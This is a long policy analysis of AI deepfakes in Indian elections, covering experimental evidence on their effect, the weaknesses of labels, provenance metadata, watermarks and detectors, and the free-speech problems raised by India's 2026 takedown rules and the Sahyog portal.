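The gap is large, but comparing the lie with an apology makes the lie look more effective than it is. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so part of the gap probably reflects the harm done by confessing. A politician who said nothing might have done as well as the liar. The researchers estimated that doubts about the footage explained only about a sixth of the effect. Most participants were students, and they were judging foreigners they had probably never heard of. The results don't show that voters now disregard video evidence, but they cast some doubt on the earlier finding that a false denial seldom works against video.

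People seem most willing to doubt recordings they dislike. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked participants to tell real political videos from fake ones. Partisanship affected their verdicts on real videos more than on fake ones. A supporter of an Indian party who sees a video of its leader taking a bribe may therefore need little encouragement to call it AI-generated.

Warnings about fakes could feed that reaction. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), who tested the effect of falsely labelling an authentic speech a deepfake, argue that people hear about disinformation more often than they encounter it. Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of over 194,000 participants in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If Indians are similar, an official who repeatedly says deepfakes are everywhere could increase the liar's dividend. No experiment has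 tested whether speeches like Birla's or Vaishnaw's have this effect.

### Is the fear exaggerated?

Experiments show how a deepfake can affect people who watch it, but not how often that happens in an election. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that WIRED magazine had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Campaigning was the most common use among these, with 19 cases, and one candidate with laryngitis used a cloned voice to speak to voters. They estimated that making the content in each deceptive case without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

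They also cite counts showing that cheapfakes outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the 2024 American election, about ten to one at an Indian fact-checker, and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh. One Indian cheapfake removed the word "not" from a speech by the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict Modi's victory. They argue that misinformation succeeds because people want to hear it, that those people don't demand high quality, and that making more of it mainly serves partisans who already agree.

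Similarly, Wack, Walker and colleagues, who track political deepfakes, write in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (2025) that only a fraction of them are deceptive. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports that most fakes came from accounts with small followings and reached few people, but the rare highly realistic images drew more engagement than most kinds of political fake. Averages over all AI content could therefore hide the few items that matter.

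There are good objections to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. They acknowledge that WIRED's list, which includes only cases that became known, may have many gaps. The German Marshall Fund's list has 133 entries, though it covers a longer period. A forged voice message sent privately to a few thousand villagers would probably appear on neither list. Also, a few hundred dollars per fake is cheap only for a forger who wants just one. An impersonator can record a single message but cannot greet a million voters by name in several languages. According to Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*, campaigns made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before India's 2024 election, at about an eighth of the cost of a call centre. Those calls were mostly outreach, but the same system could deliver false messages.

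Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument about demand may apply best to polarised, close races in which the leading parties have a similar ability to reach voters. India fits that description poorly because the BJP's WhatsApp network is much stronger than its rivals'. Even if cheaper content does little for the BJP, as Garimella suggested, a smaller party might gain more from it.

Simon and Altay argue more broadly that the danger has been overestimated because voters have settled loyalties, pay attention to only a small part of what is published, and rely on a few sources they trust. Better fakes do not solve a forger's main problem, which is getting noticed and believed. They point out that a poor video from the BBC will have more impact than an excellent one from a stranger.

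This last argument is only partly reassuring, because a deepfake can imitate a trusted source. The false Aaj Tak bulletin in Assam copied the look of a news channel, and a cloned voice can exploit people's trust in the real speaker. Sometimes a party shares the material with supporters who already trust it, as when the BJP's official account shared the suspect Maharashtra audio. Simon and Altay also limit their argument to national elections in broadly democratic systems, so it may not apply to a single seat in a state election, and much of their evidence on trusted media comes from the West.

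Fakes can also do political harm without winning any votes. Daniel Schiff, who studied the liar's dividend, told PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that deepfakes had been used "seemingly quite effectively" to stir partisan hostility in America. The Assam BJP's videos about Muslims would be concerning even if every viewer had already decided how to vote.

### Why "no evidence" proves little

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI changed election results in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. This finding is useful evidence against claims that an election was stolen with AI, but much weaker evidence that deepfakes had no effect.

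A deepfake's effect on an election is hard to measure because the election happens only once and its outcome also depends on the economy, caste alliances, candidates, turnout and many other causes. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to know who saw the fake and compare them with similar voters who did not, and hardly anyone has such records. In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Nobody knows how many stayed at home because of it, even though the message was known and the audience was limited. Researchers do not even have a list of recipients for an audio clip passed around on WhatsApp the night before polling.

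Small, concentrated effects are very hard to see in averages. About 642 million Indians voted in 2024. If a fake had switched 5,001 of them, it could have reversed a 10,000-vote margin while changing the national vote by less than a thousandth of one per cent, which no poll could detect. Experiments can also miss small effects. With about 316 people watching each type of video, the American housing study would probably miss a difference of a few percentage points in how people voted.

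The same lack of records weakens confident claims of harm. In August 2024 Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect the vote, but that nobody knew by how much. That prediction is hard to disprove because a change of even a few votes would make it true. The evidence so far suggests that a single fake is unlikely to cause a large swing, but it does not rule out small swings in close seats.

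### Would Indian voters react the same way?

None of these experiments took place in India. Their participants were American, British, Irish, Austrian, Dutch and German, and most answered online surveys alone. The Americans and Dutch reacted almost identically to the Pelosi and Buma fakes despite having very different party systems, which is some reason to think the basic psychology also applies in India. The experiments are probably less representative of how Indians receive fakes, and from whom.

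Experimenters usually show participants a clip with no sender, or with one that means nothing to them, while on WhatsApp the clip may come from an uncle. In Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), an interview about a large Indian study, a researcher says misinformation travels through families, caste groups and local chats where trust is personal. Children learn to defer to their elders, so they do not question what a parent forwards. If Simon and Altay are right that a clip's source matters more than its quality, such trust makes Indian voters more vulnerable than the survey results suggest.

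Private messaging also makes a fake harder to correct. *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (2024) reports that 525 participants were about twice as likely to share almost any type of content privately as publicly. Garimella said in *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* that fact-checkers had already dealt with 40% of the viral content people were forwarding, often many times, but it kept spreading. A fact-check that works in an experiment, where everyone reads it straight after the video, may never reach people who see the video in a family group chat.

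But the same networks may limit how many votes a fake can change. In *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, Garimella, Nayak and colleagues (2024) classified 604 viral items from private groups in one Indian village. National politics was prominent, and the messages overwhelmingly favoured one party. If most fakes also reach people who already support the side that made them, they will harden opinions more often than change them. The forger in the calculation above has to reach the leader's supporters, who are in different groups.

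Dubbing a politician into another language could make a deepfake easier or harder to detect. A native speaker will notice a clumsy dub, but a voter in Tamil Nadu who has never heard a Hindi-speaking politician speak Tamil doesn't know how the real voice would sound. The finding that text deceives as well as video comes from Americans who read easily enough to complete online surveys. Among Indians who read little, a familiar voice may well be more persuasive than a typed rumour, which would give audio and video an advantage that the American figures do not show. An experiment could test this by giving voters the same false story in their own language as text, audio and video, forwarded by either a relative or a stranger.

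## Can labels, watermarks and detectors do what the rules ask?

A platform can label synthetic content only if it knows the content is synthetic. It can ask the person uploading the file, read the file's provenance metadata, look for a watermark in the picture or sound, or run a classifier, which is software that estimates whether a file is synthetic. Only the classifier can work without cooperation from the people who made and posted the file, but it makes a lot of mistakes.

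### Asking the uploader

Declaring AI content takes little effort, and honest users supply many of the labels. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined AI labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. On Instagram and TikTok, where the researchers could see who had applied each label, creators had added about 40% of them. All four platforms let users declare AI content, but X did not require it, and Instagram's requirement did not cover still images.

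Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which posts with AI labels drew less engagement, so even an advertiser with a harmless AI video may prefer to lie and tick "no". The researchers found 43 deepfakes among posts they had collected with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and only one had a caption that mentioned AI.

### Signed metadata

The best-known standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe and Meta. It works like this:

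1. The AI tool produces the file and writes a record of which tool made it and how.
2. Software calculates a short code from the file's contents and adds it to the record. Any later change to the contents would produce a different code.
3. The tool's operator signs the record with a secret key. A digital certificate, of a type called X.509 according to Microsoft, links that key to the operator.
4. If somebody edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed entry and keeps the old ones.
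5. When somebody uploads the file, the platform checks the signature, the certificate and the code. If they all match, the platform knows who vouches for the record and that nobody has altered the file since.
6. The platform shows the user a label.

The signature proves where the record came from, but not that the picture is truthful. A genuine photograph with a false caption would pass every check. The record is also easy to lose. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) explains that a screenshot doesn't carry it over, and that platforms that don't support the standard may strip it out. A platform can learn very little from a missing record, because most genuine files have none either.

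Even platforms that read the metadata tend to discard it. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found that most of the original signals were missing. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to the downloaded copy. If a voter saves an AI video from Instagram and sends it to a family WhatsApp group, the relatives will probably receive it without the metadata or the label.

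Companies also use different formats. Meta's AI tool marks its images with a metadata field from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry. The council reports that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-made, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. WITNESS's *Trust in What We See* (2026) notes that the Indian rules require permanent metadata but name no open standard for it, so a company could comply with a format that no platform reads.

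### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image in ways too small to see, leaving a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in files from Google, OpenAI and Runway, a video company. After they uploaded and downloaded their test files, the main signals left were the ones that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for.

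Watermarks only help if the generator adds them. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) notes that both C2PA and SynthID depend on voluntary adoption and offer no protection against generators whose developers decline to take part. Models with downloadable weights need not add a mark, so forgers who run them on their own laptops are the least likely to produce marked files. The IT Rules also barely reach these forgers.

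A watermark also needs a detector that other people can use. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

### How often platforms label AI uploads

Researchers can test platforms by uploading AI content and checking whether the platforms label it. In its first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues then uploaded 59 files from ten tools in September, and the platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%.

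| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Labelling has probably improved, since all three platforms in both audits did better in the second. The size of Instagram's jump is less certain because Rijsbosch and colleagues had only 17 files to upload there, so each file changes the result by about six percentage points. Their files also came from a different mix of tools.

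Most of the failures in September were avoidable, because 18 of the 23 uploads that received no label came from tools that had put a machine-readable signal in the file. A Runway image, for instance, carried ordinary metadata, a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. Instagram and X labelled it, but TikTok did not, although it lists C2PA among its detection methods.

Labels can also be hard to find. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the researchers' larger collection of posts appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. That doesn't seem to meet India's requirement that labels be prominent.

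Results were worse for posts by real users. Of the 43 deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through searches on risky subjects, only 14, or 33%, had a platform label. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count only the fakes they recognised. The gap between 61% and 33% probably exists because people who want to deceive choose tools that leave no mark, or post copies that have lost their mark. Indicator and Rijsbosch and colleagues tested only public platforms, not WhatsApp.

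### Software that looks for fakes

If a file has no mark, the platform has to rely on a classifier. Developers train it on many files known to be real or fake. Some classifiers detect faint patterns that generators leave in the pixels, and others detect unnatural changes between frames or details that make no sense in the scene. The classifier gives each new file a score, and the platform chooses the threshold above which it treats a file as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine videos.

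Detectors may catch few fakes unless they also flag many genuine videos. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, using simulations of the compression applied by WhatsApp, Instagram and four other services. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of genuine videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. D3, the detector with the best overall score, caught 74% at its normal setting but also flagged 44% of the genuine videos.

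Compression accounts for part of this. Researchers often score detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One detector, WaveRep, dropped from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of re-encoding. A video can be re-encoded each time someone saves it from one app and uploads it to another, so the fakes that have been re-uploaded most often may be the hardest to detect.

Detectors perform worse on videos from unfamiliar generators, even without heavy compression. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 synthetic videos of people speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience, which is how most fakes of politicians look. Nine detectors that had scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on an older test scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on these videos. Human viewers, who watched without sound, recognised only 52.6% of the fakes.

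This does not show the best that a large company could do. The nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, and a platform can retrain its own software whenever a new generator appears. Commercial services also tend to do better than free ones. When Deshmukh and colleagues compared 36 systems on 100 difficult images, the paid services had the best typical results. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, which may explain why Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in the platform's labelling of videos uploaded that summer. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an earlier test in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on fakes that people had shared on social media in 2024.

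### Voices in Indian languages

Audio matters particularly in India, where the Deepfakes Analysis Unit saw more faked audio than full visual fakes in 2024. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained voice detectors on only English and Chinese, then tested them on 46 languages. The detectors made few errors in English and Chinese but did noticeably worse in other languages, especially French and Hindi. Longer training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

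*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a detection company's paper about its own product, reports that the detector caught 741,577 of 741,594 synthetic clips in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, or 99.998%. The collection contained no genuine speech, so a program that called every clip fake would have scored 100%. The company acknowledges that the test does not measure false alarms. When other researchers added genuine speech to the same collection, three older detectors had error rates of between 8% and 93%, measured at the setting where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged.

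### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose people upload 1,000,000 videos, of which 1% are synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of the synthetic videos but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic videos and 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so only about 16% of its flags would be right.

In general, the share of flags that are right is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of uploads that are synthetic, *t* is the share of synthetic uploads that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of genuine uploads that it flags. The table gives this share for the example, for the same detector on a platform with ten times as many fakes, and for WaveRep at the strict setting in the test by Liu and colleagues.

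| Detector | Share of uploads that are synthetic | Fakes caught per million uploads | Genuine videos flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| The same detector | 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| WaveRep (catches 14%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1% | about 1,400 | 9,900 | 12% |

The 1% is an assumption. The share of deepfakes was lower in Garimella's sample of viral WhatsApp messages, but it was 11% among the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through risky search terms. If 1% is about right, the detector in the example could flag at most about one in a thousand genuine videos for 90% of its flags to be correct.

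Human reviewers would not help much. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of their clips to 212 students and 13 AI specialists, who correctly told real from fake 54.7% of the time. They would have scored about the same by calling every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students. Reviewers can look for other evidence, such as the original recording or a witness, but that takes time. YouTube has a more practical safeguard. It lets creators remove a label based only on its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals. The drawback is that forgers can also remove labels this way.

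### What a correct label does to a viewer

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether viewers disregard a deepfake that carries an accurate warning. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

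In the second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of the video. Among those who received the specific warning that the video was fake, this fell to 47%, compared with 10% in the control group. A third experiment, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat in a fully AI-generated video, gave a similar result. Even among participants who accepted that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% based a guilty verdict on it.

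These figures may exaggerate the effect on voters. Only 34 people in the second experiment saw the deepfake with the specific warning. The official was fictional, so participants had almost no other information for judging whether the official took a bribe. They may reasonably have answered according to the story they were shown, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that gave participants more background. In it, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning again reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. To the researchers' surprise, participants found the witness more believable with an Indian accent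 than with a British one. This may be because listeners notice flaws in a synthetic voice less easily when the accent is unfamiliar.

Wrong labels also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky attached the deepfake warning to a genuine video of the confession, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty based on the video fell from 90% to 66%. A classifier's false alarm can therefore give a politician caught on camera a liar's dividend, even if the politician never claims the video is fake.

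### What happens to everything without a label

Labels also affect how people judge posts without them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 Americans and Europeans true and false news posts with AI-made or human-made images. Labels helped slightly with the posts they are meant for, false claims with AI images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of these when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But labels made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

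Two other studies found the same side effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports, from experiments with 11,044 people, that labelling only some AI content made the rest seem more authentic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan measured the size of the effect among 877 Germans. Labelling an AI image reduced its perceived authenticity by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much.

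The gain in credibility for unlabelled items is welcome when they are genuine news photographs. But cheapfakes also go without labels, and an Indian fact-checker found about ten of them for every AI fake. If one labelled deepfake loses 0.27 in credibility and ten cheapfakes gain about 0.05 each, the cheapfakes' total gain is roughly twice the deepfake's loss. This crude sum assumes that Indians react like the German participants and see each item equally often, but it suggests that labels could make matters worse in a country where most fakes do not involve AI.

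Labels are also unlikely to make openly synthetic campaign material less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an American experiment in which 94.6% of participants who saw an authorship label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far the messages changed participants' views. The experiment tested written policy arguments, but voters who see a label on a speech by a party's cloned leader may likewise know how it was made and still agree with it.

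### The detectors India is paying for

The government is funding its own detectors. IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha in July that 13 projects had been approved under the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) at Jodhpur and Madras are developing Saakshya, which uses several AI agents together to detect deepfakes. AI Vishleshak is meant to improve detection of forged audio and video. IIT Kharagpur is working on a system to detect cloned voices in real time. This could help against fake phone calls, which platform labels cannot cover.

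The IANS report gives no accuracy figures for any of them. A useful test would cover both real and fake speech in several Indian languages, including compressed clips from generators not used in training. Without the false-alarm rate, neither a platform nor a court could tell how far to trust a positive result.

### Which demands companies can meet

Companies that run AI tools as online services can meet most of their labelling duties now. They can put a visible label on an image, attach metadata and leave out any button for removing them. The European Union also began requiring machine-readable marks in August 2026, giving existing systems four extra months to comply. But the companies cannot make the metadata permanent, because they do not control what happens to a file after it leaves their service.

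Large platforms can ask every uploader for a declaration, read the common marks and display a label where people will see it. The 18 marked files that went unlabelled in September show that platforms still have ordinary engineering work to do. They can also recognise many copies of a fake they have already identified by comparing a compact "fingerprint" of each new file with the known fake's.

Checking an unmarked file is much harder. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team examined provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints and concluded that no single technology can reliably tell AI content from authentic media. WITNESS objects that India kept its requirement for automated verification even though detectors are unreliable. A platform can meet a duty to take reasonable technical measures by combining these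 tools and treating a classifier's score as a reason to look more closely, but no platform could meet a duty to ensure that synthetic content never appears without a label.

The two-hour limit for impersonation complaints puts the most strain on detection, because the platform may have to judge a compressed recording with no metadata, in a language its software handles badly. A classifier can score the recording in seconds, but on current evidence the platform should not rely on that score to decide whether the recording stays up.

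## Do the rules themselves endanger free speech?

A platform that cannot tell whether a recording is genuine but must decide within two or three hours will sometimes remove lawful speech. India's constitution permits some restrictions on speech. The dispute over the February 2026 rules is about who may impose such restrictions, on what grounds and by what procedure.

### What the constitution permits

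Article 19(1)(a) of the constitution gives citizens freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) lets the state restrict that freedom by law if the restriction is reasonable and serves one of eight listed interests. Three of these are national: India's sovereignty and integrity, its security, and good relations with other countries. The other five are public order, decency or morality, and the prevention of defamation, contempt of court and incitement to an offence.

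Falsehood is not on the list, so the government cannot ban a deepfake merely because it is untrue. It has to show, for example, that a forged confession defames a politician or that a fabricated riot threatens public order. Most seriously harmful fakes would probably fall under one of the listed grounds. A fake that only confuses voters, which is part of what Birla warned about, would be harder to ban.

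In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the IT Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. The judges held that people may discuss and even advocate an unpopular cause, and that the state may intervene only when speech becomes incitement. The Court upheld section 69A, which lets the government block content, because the grounds for blocking are narrow and the section comes with safeguards.

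The court also narrowed section 79(3)(b) but kept it. This clause ends a platform's safe harbour if it ignores a notice. A platform has to act only on a court order or a notification from the government or its agency, and only if the unlawful act falls under Article 19(2). The judges doubted that companies like Google and Facebook could decide which of millions of requests were legitimate.

The judgment left room for argument about what a government notification is. Section 79(3)(b) could be read as letting officials tell platforms to remove content, or as only describing what happens to a platform that ignores an order made under another power, such as section 69A. Most of the current litigation is about which reading is right.

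### Two routes to a takedown

Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes section 69A, which permits blocking on specified grounds, from section 79, which targets unlawful content in general.

| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A power to order blocking | A condition of safe harbour |
| Who uses it | The IT and broadcasting ministries | Authorised officials in central ministries, state governments and the police |
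| Grounds | Mainly national security, foreign relations and public order | Any unlawful content |
| The user's position | The 2009 blocking rules provide for notice and a hearing | No hearing |
| Review | A committee examines the request | The ministry or state government reviews its own notices periodically |
| If the platform refuses | Its staff risk up to seven years in prison | It risks losing safe harbour |

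The choice of procedure matters most to the person who wrote the post. A committee would struggle to find that a joke about a chief minister endangers national security, but an official using section 79(3)(b) can call the joke defamatory without having to consult the comedian.

Section 69A is still far from ideal. In an emergency, officials can block content first and go to the committee within 48 hours. The 2009 rules also keep requests and orders confidential. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) attributes the lack of official figures on their volume to this confidentiality.

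One section 69A order concerned the AI summit itself. On 20 February the journalist Anna M. M. Vetticad asked on X why the BJP had called an opposition protest at the summit a "national shame". Three days later X told her that MeitY had ordered it to block the post, according to The Wire's *Bulk Upload of URLs, Speedy FIRs*. If officials can use section 69A against a post like that, moving every takedown to it would not end the threat to free speech, even though it has stronger safeguards.

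Most notices under section 79(3)(b) go through Sahyog, a portal that the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre launched in October 2024. According to the manual for state agencies, which The Wire obtained, an official picks a platform from a menu, enters one web address or uploads many at once, and selects reasons from a list. Attaching evidence is optional. The platform can ask for more information or explain why it won't comply, but the official decides whether to accept the explanation. The manual's list of "stakeholders" includes ministries, agencies and intermediaries, but not the people whose posts are removed.

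If a request goes unanswered for 48 hours, the manual also lets officials upload a first information report, the document that opens a police investigation. The 48-hour period predates the three-hour limit.

In May the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026), which Vaishnaw also heads, authorised its Joint Secretary (Films) to send notices under section 79(3)(b). The notification covers only unlawful information under one clause of the Cinematograph Act, on film piracy, so it is not a general power over news.

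### Is three hours enough?

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) objected on the day MeitY notified the rules. It argued that the "impossibly short timelines eliminate any meaningful human review", in a statement reproduced in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026). Newsreel Asia (2026) explains that review takes time because judging whether a post is defamatory, obscene or satirical requires understanding its context and often its local meaning, in a country with many languages.

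Users have even less chance to respond. Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer in New Delhi, put the chance of getting a court to stop even the most perverse order within three hours at "0.00%". Karmakar also called the deadline the most aggressive in the world, according to *India cracks down on satirists* (Khandekar, 2026).

The government has a reasonable case for requiring fast removal. A forged concession speech can keep a candidate's supporters from voting before a judge has read the petition against it. Because the effect of a fake seems to fade within about a week, a forger gains most by releasing it in the final hours before a vote. Fabricated nude pictures of a woman also get copied more with every hour they stay online.

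Officials can also argue that the platform is not supposed to decide whether a post is legal. Each notice must include a senior officer's reasons, so in principle the officer has considered the law before the three hours begin. That is a good answer if the officer did so carefully. But if the platform only carries out the decision and the user hears about it afterwards, nobody outside the government has reviewed the post before it is removed.

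The argument for speed is also much stronger for some content than for the rest. Newsreel Asia proposes a fast track, with temporary blocking, for urgent harms such as intimate images and credible threats, and more time for disputed speech. A forged message about polling could reasonably go on the fast track too, while an article criticising a minister could wait a day without much risk to anyone. The February rules make no such distinction when the notice comes from an official.

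### Do platforms remove when in doubt?

A platform earns almost nothing from any single post, so it loses little by wrongly removing one but may have to defend itself in court if it wrongly keeps one. WITNESS therefore warned that the new deadlines could encourage companies to remove legitimate content, and IFF expects them to automate.

Companies refused some requests under the old deadline. X told the Karnataka High Court that it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 government removal requests it received between January and June 2025, or about 91%, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. The penalty also seems to be more of a threat than a practice, since a parliamentary panel found that no platform had ever lost safe harbour over delayed compliance, as ThePrint's *Sahyog portal* (2026) reported. The threat can still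 change a company's behaviour, particularly if it has hundreds of millions of users in India.

Meta appears to have stopped checking many of the notices it gets. According to Dureja's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, a summary of an Indian Express investigation, the company connected its systems to Sahyog so that content flagged there comes down without separate human review. The fact-check unit of the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, called a report of this misleading, according to News On AIR (2026). But Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) reported that the unit also argued that Indians post too much for human moderators to review everything, which is closer to defending automation than denying it.

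It is also irrelevant, because Meta would need to review only the posts that officials flag. Facebook and Instagram received about 180,000 orders between March and July 2026, or nearly 1,200 a day. If each order took ten minutes to review, 25 people working eight-hour shifts could handle a day's orders. At an hour each, Meta would need about 150 people. It would need more in practice, because orders come in bursts and in many languages, and some cover several posts, but it could still afford them. Meta chose to give up human review, although the deadline does make automation tempting.

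Automatic removal also makes it easier to abuse the system with a fake notice. In November 2026 X told the Delhi High Court that takedown notices against the accounts of IFF and the digital rights group SFLC.in, supposedly sent at the request of Delhi Police, were fake. X discovered this through an internal investigation, which is hard to finish in three hours. The court closed the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Notices purportedly issued at police’s behest for takedown of IFF, SFLC accounts* (2026).

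### Users without a hearing

IFF complains that people whose content is removed often get neither a copy of the notice nor a hearing. Meta says it generally tells users which government authority asked it to restrict their content. It does not do so in India, citing "legal obligations and regulatory considerations", as Dureja reports.

Officials reply that the government has already tightened the process. When MeitY decided in October 2025 that only senior officers could send notices, Vaishnaw said the change "will increase government transparency", according to Eastern Mirror (2025). IFF objected that the ministry had not published a draft first, although government policy since 2014 has been to allow at least 30 days for comment, according to Scroll's *Centre amends IT Rules*.

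Police do not always follow even the new requirement about rank. Singh (2026) reported in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* that the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta received two notices through X from police in Uttar Pradesh. One concerned a post showing a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other a post showing pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta said that both notices came from inspectors, who are several ranks below the Deputy Inspector General the rules require, and that senior officers in the two districts knew nothing about them. This is Gupta's account, but an officer's rank is easy to check, and a platform that checked would have had a good reason to refuse the notices.

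The Punjab and Haryana High Court's ruling and MeitY's December advisory should let more users see the notices against them. But neither provides a hearing before removal, and a user who learns the reason afterwards still has to pay for a lawyer to contest the removal.

IFF also fears that the rules could expose a user's identity to a complainant without a court order. Harassers could then pose as victims to unmask a critic. The rules should prevent this because they allow disclosure only where the law requires it, but the company has to work out when that is the case. A clause requiring a court order would be much safer.

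### Judging speech about one's own government

The officials who decide whether criticism is unlawful often work for the government it criticises. In March, X blocked Dr Nimo Yadav, a satirical account run by Prateek Sharma, at the request of Indian authorities. One of the posts read "Elect a clown, expect a circus." Khandekar reports that a government lawyer defended the request in court by saying the posts showed Modi in "bad taste". Bad taste is not one of the eight grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2), and "decency or morality", which is one, would have to be read very broadly to cover the circus joke.

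The Delhi High Court ordered X to restore the account in April but left the cited posts blocked. Khandekar does not say which legal route the authorities used, so the case is evidence about official attitudes to satire more than about the February rules.

The government responds that its notices mostly concern crime. It says most of the content its cybercrime centre flagged over two years involved international financial fraud, sexual abuse of children, or offences against women and children. It adds that only authorised bodies can send notices and that ministries and states review them periodically. But the cybercrime centre is only one of many senders, so its record doesn't show what state police flag. The government is also reviewing its own notices, which does little to reassure people who mock its leader.

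In September 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment to the IT Rules by two judges to one, after the comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged it. MeitY's amendment had created a conflict of interest by allowing a government fact-check unit to identify false information about the central government's own business. Platforms that kept such content would have risked losing their safe harbour. The deciding judge found the phrase "fake, false or misleading" too vague and held that the government could not restrict speech on grounds outside Article 19(2).

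The government had chosen the Press Information Bureau's unit for this role. In August 2026, the same unit called the report about Meta and the government's takedown orders misleading. Under the rule the court struck down, platforms would have had to consider carefully whether to leave that report online.

### Does checking every upload amount to general monitoring?

IFF argues that the duty to use automated tools against unlawful synthetic content turns platforms "from neutral conduits into active censors of speech". It says this conflicts with section 79 and *Shreya Singhal*, under which platforms respond to specific orders.

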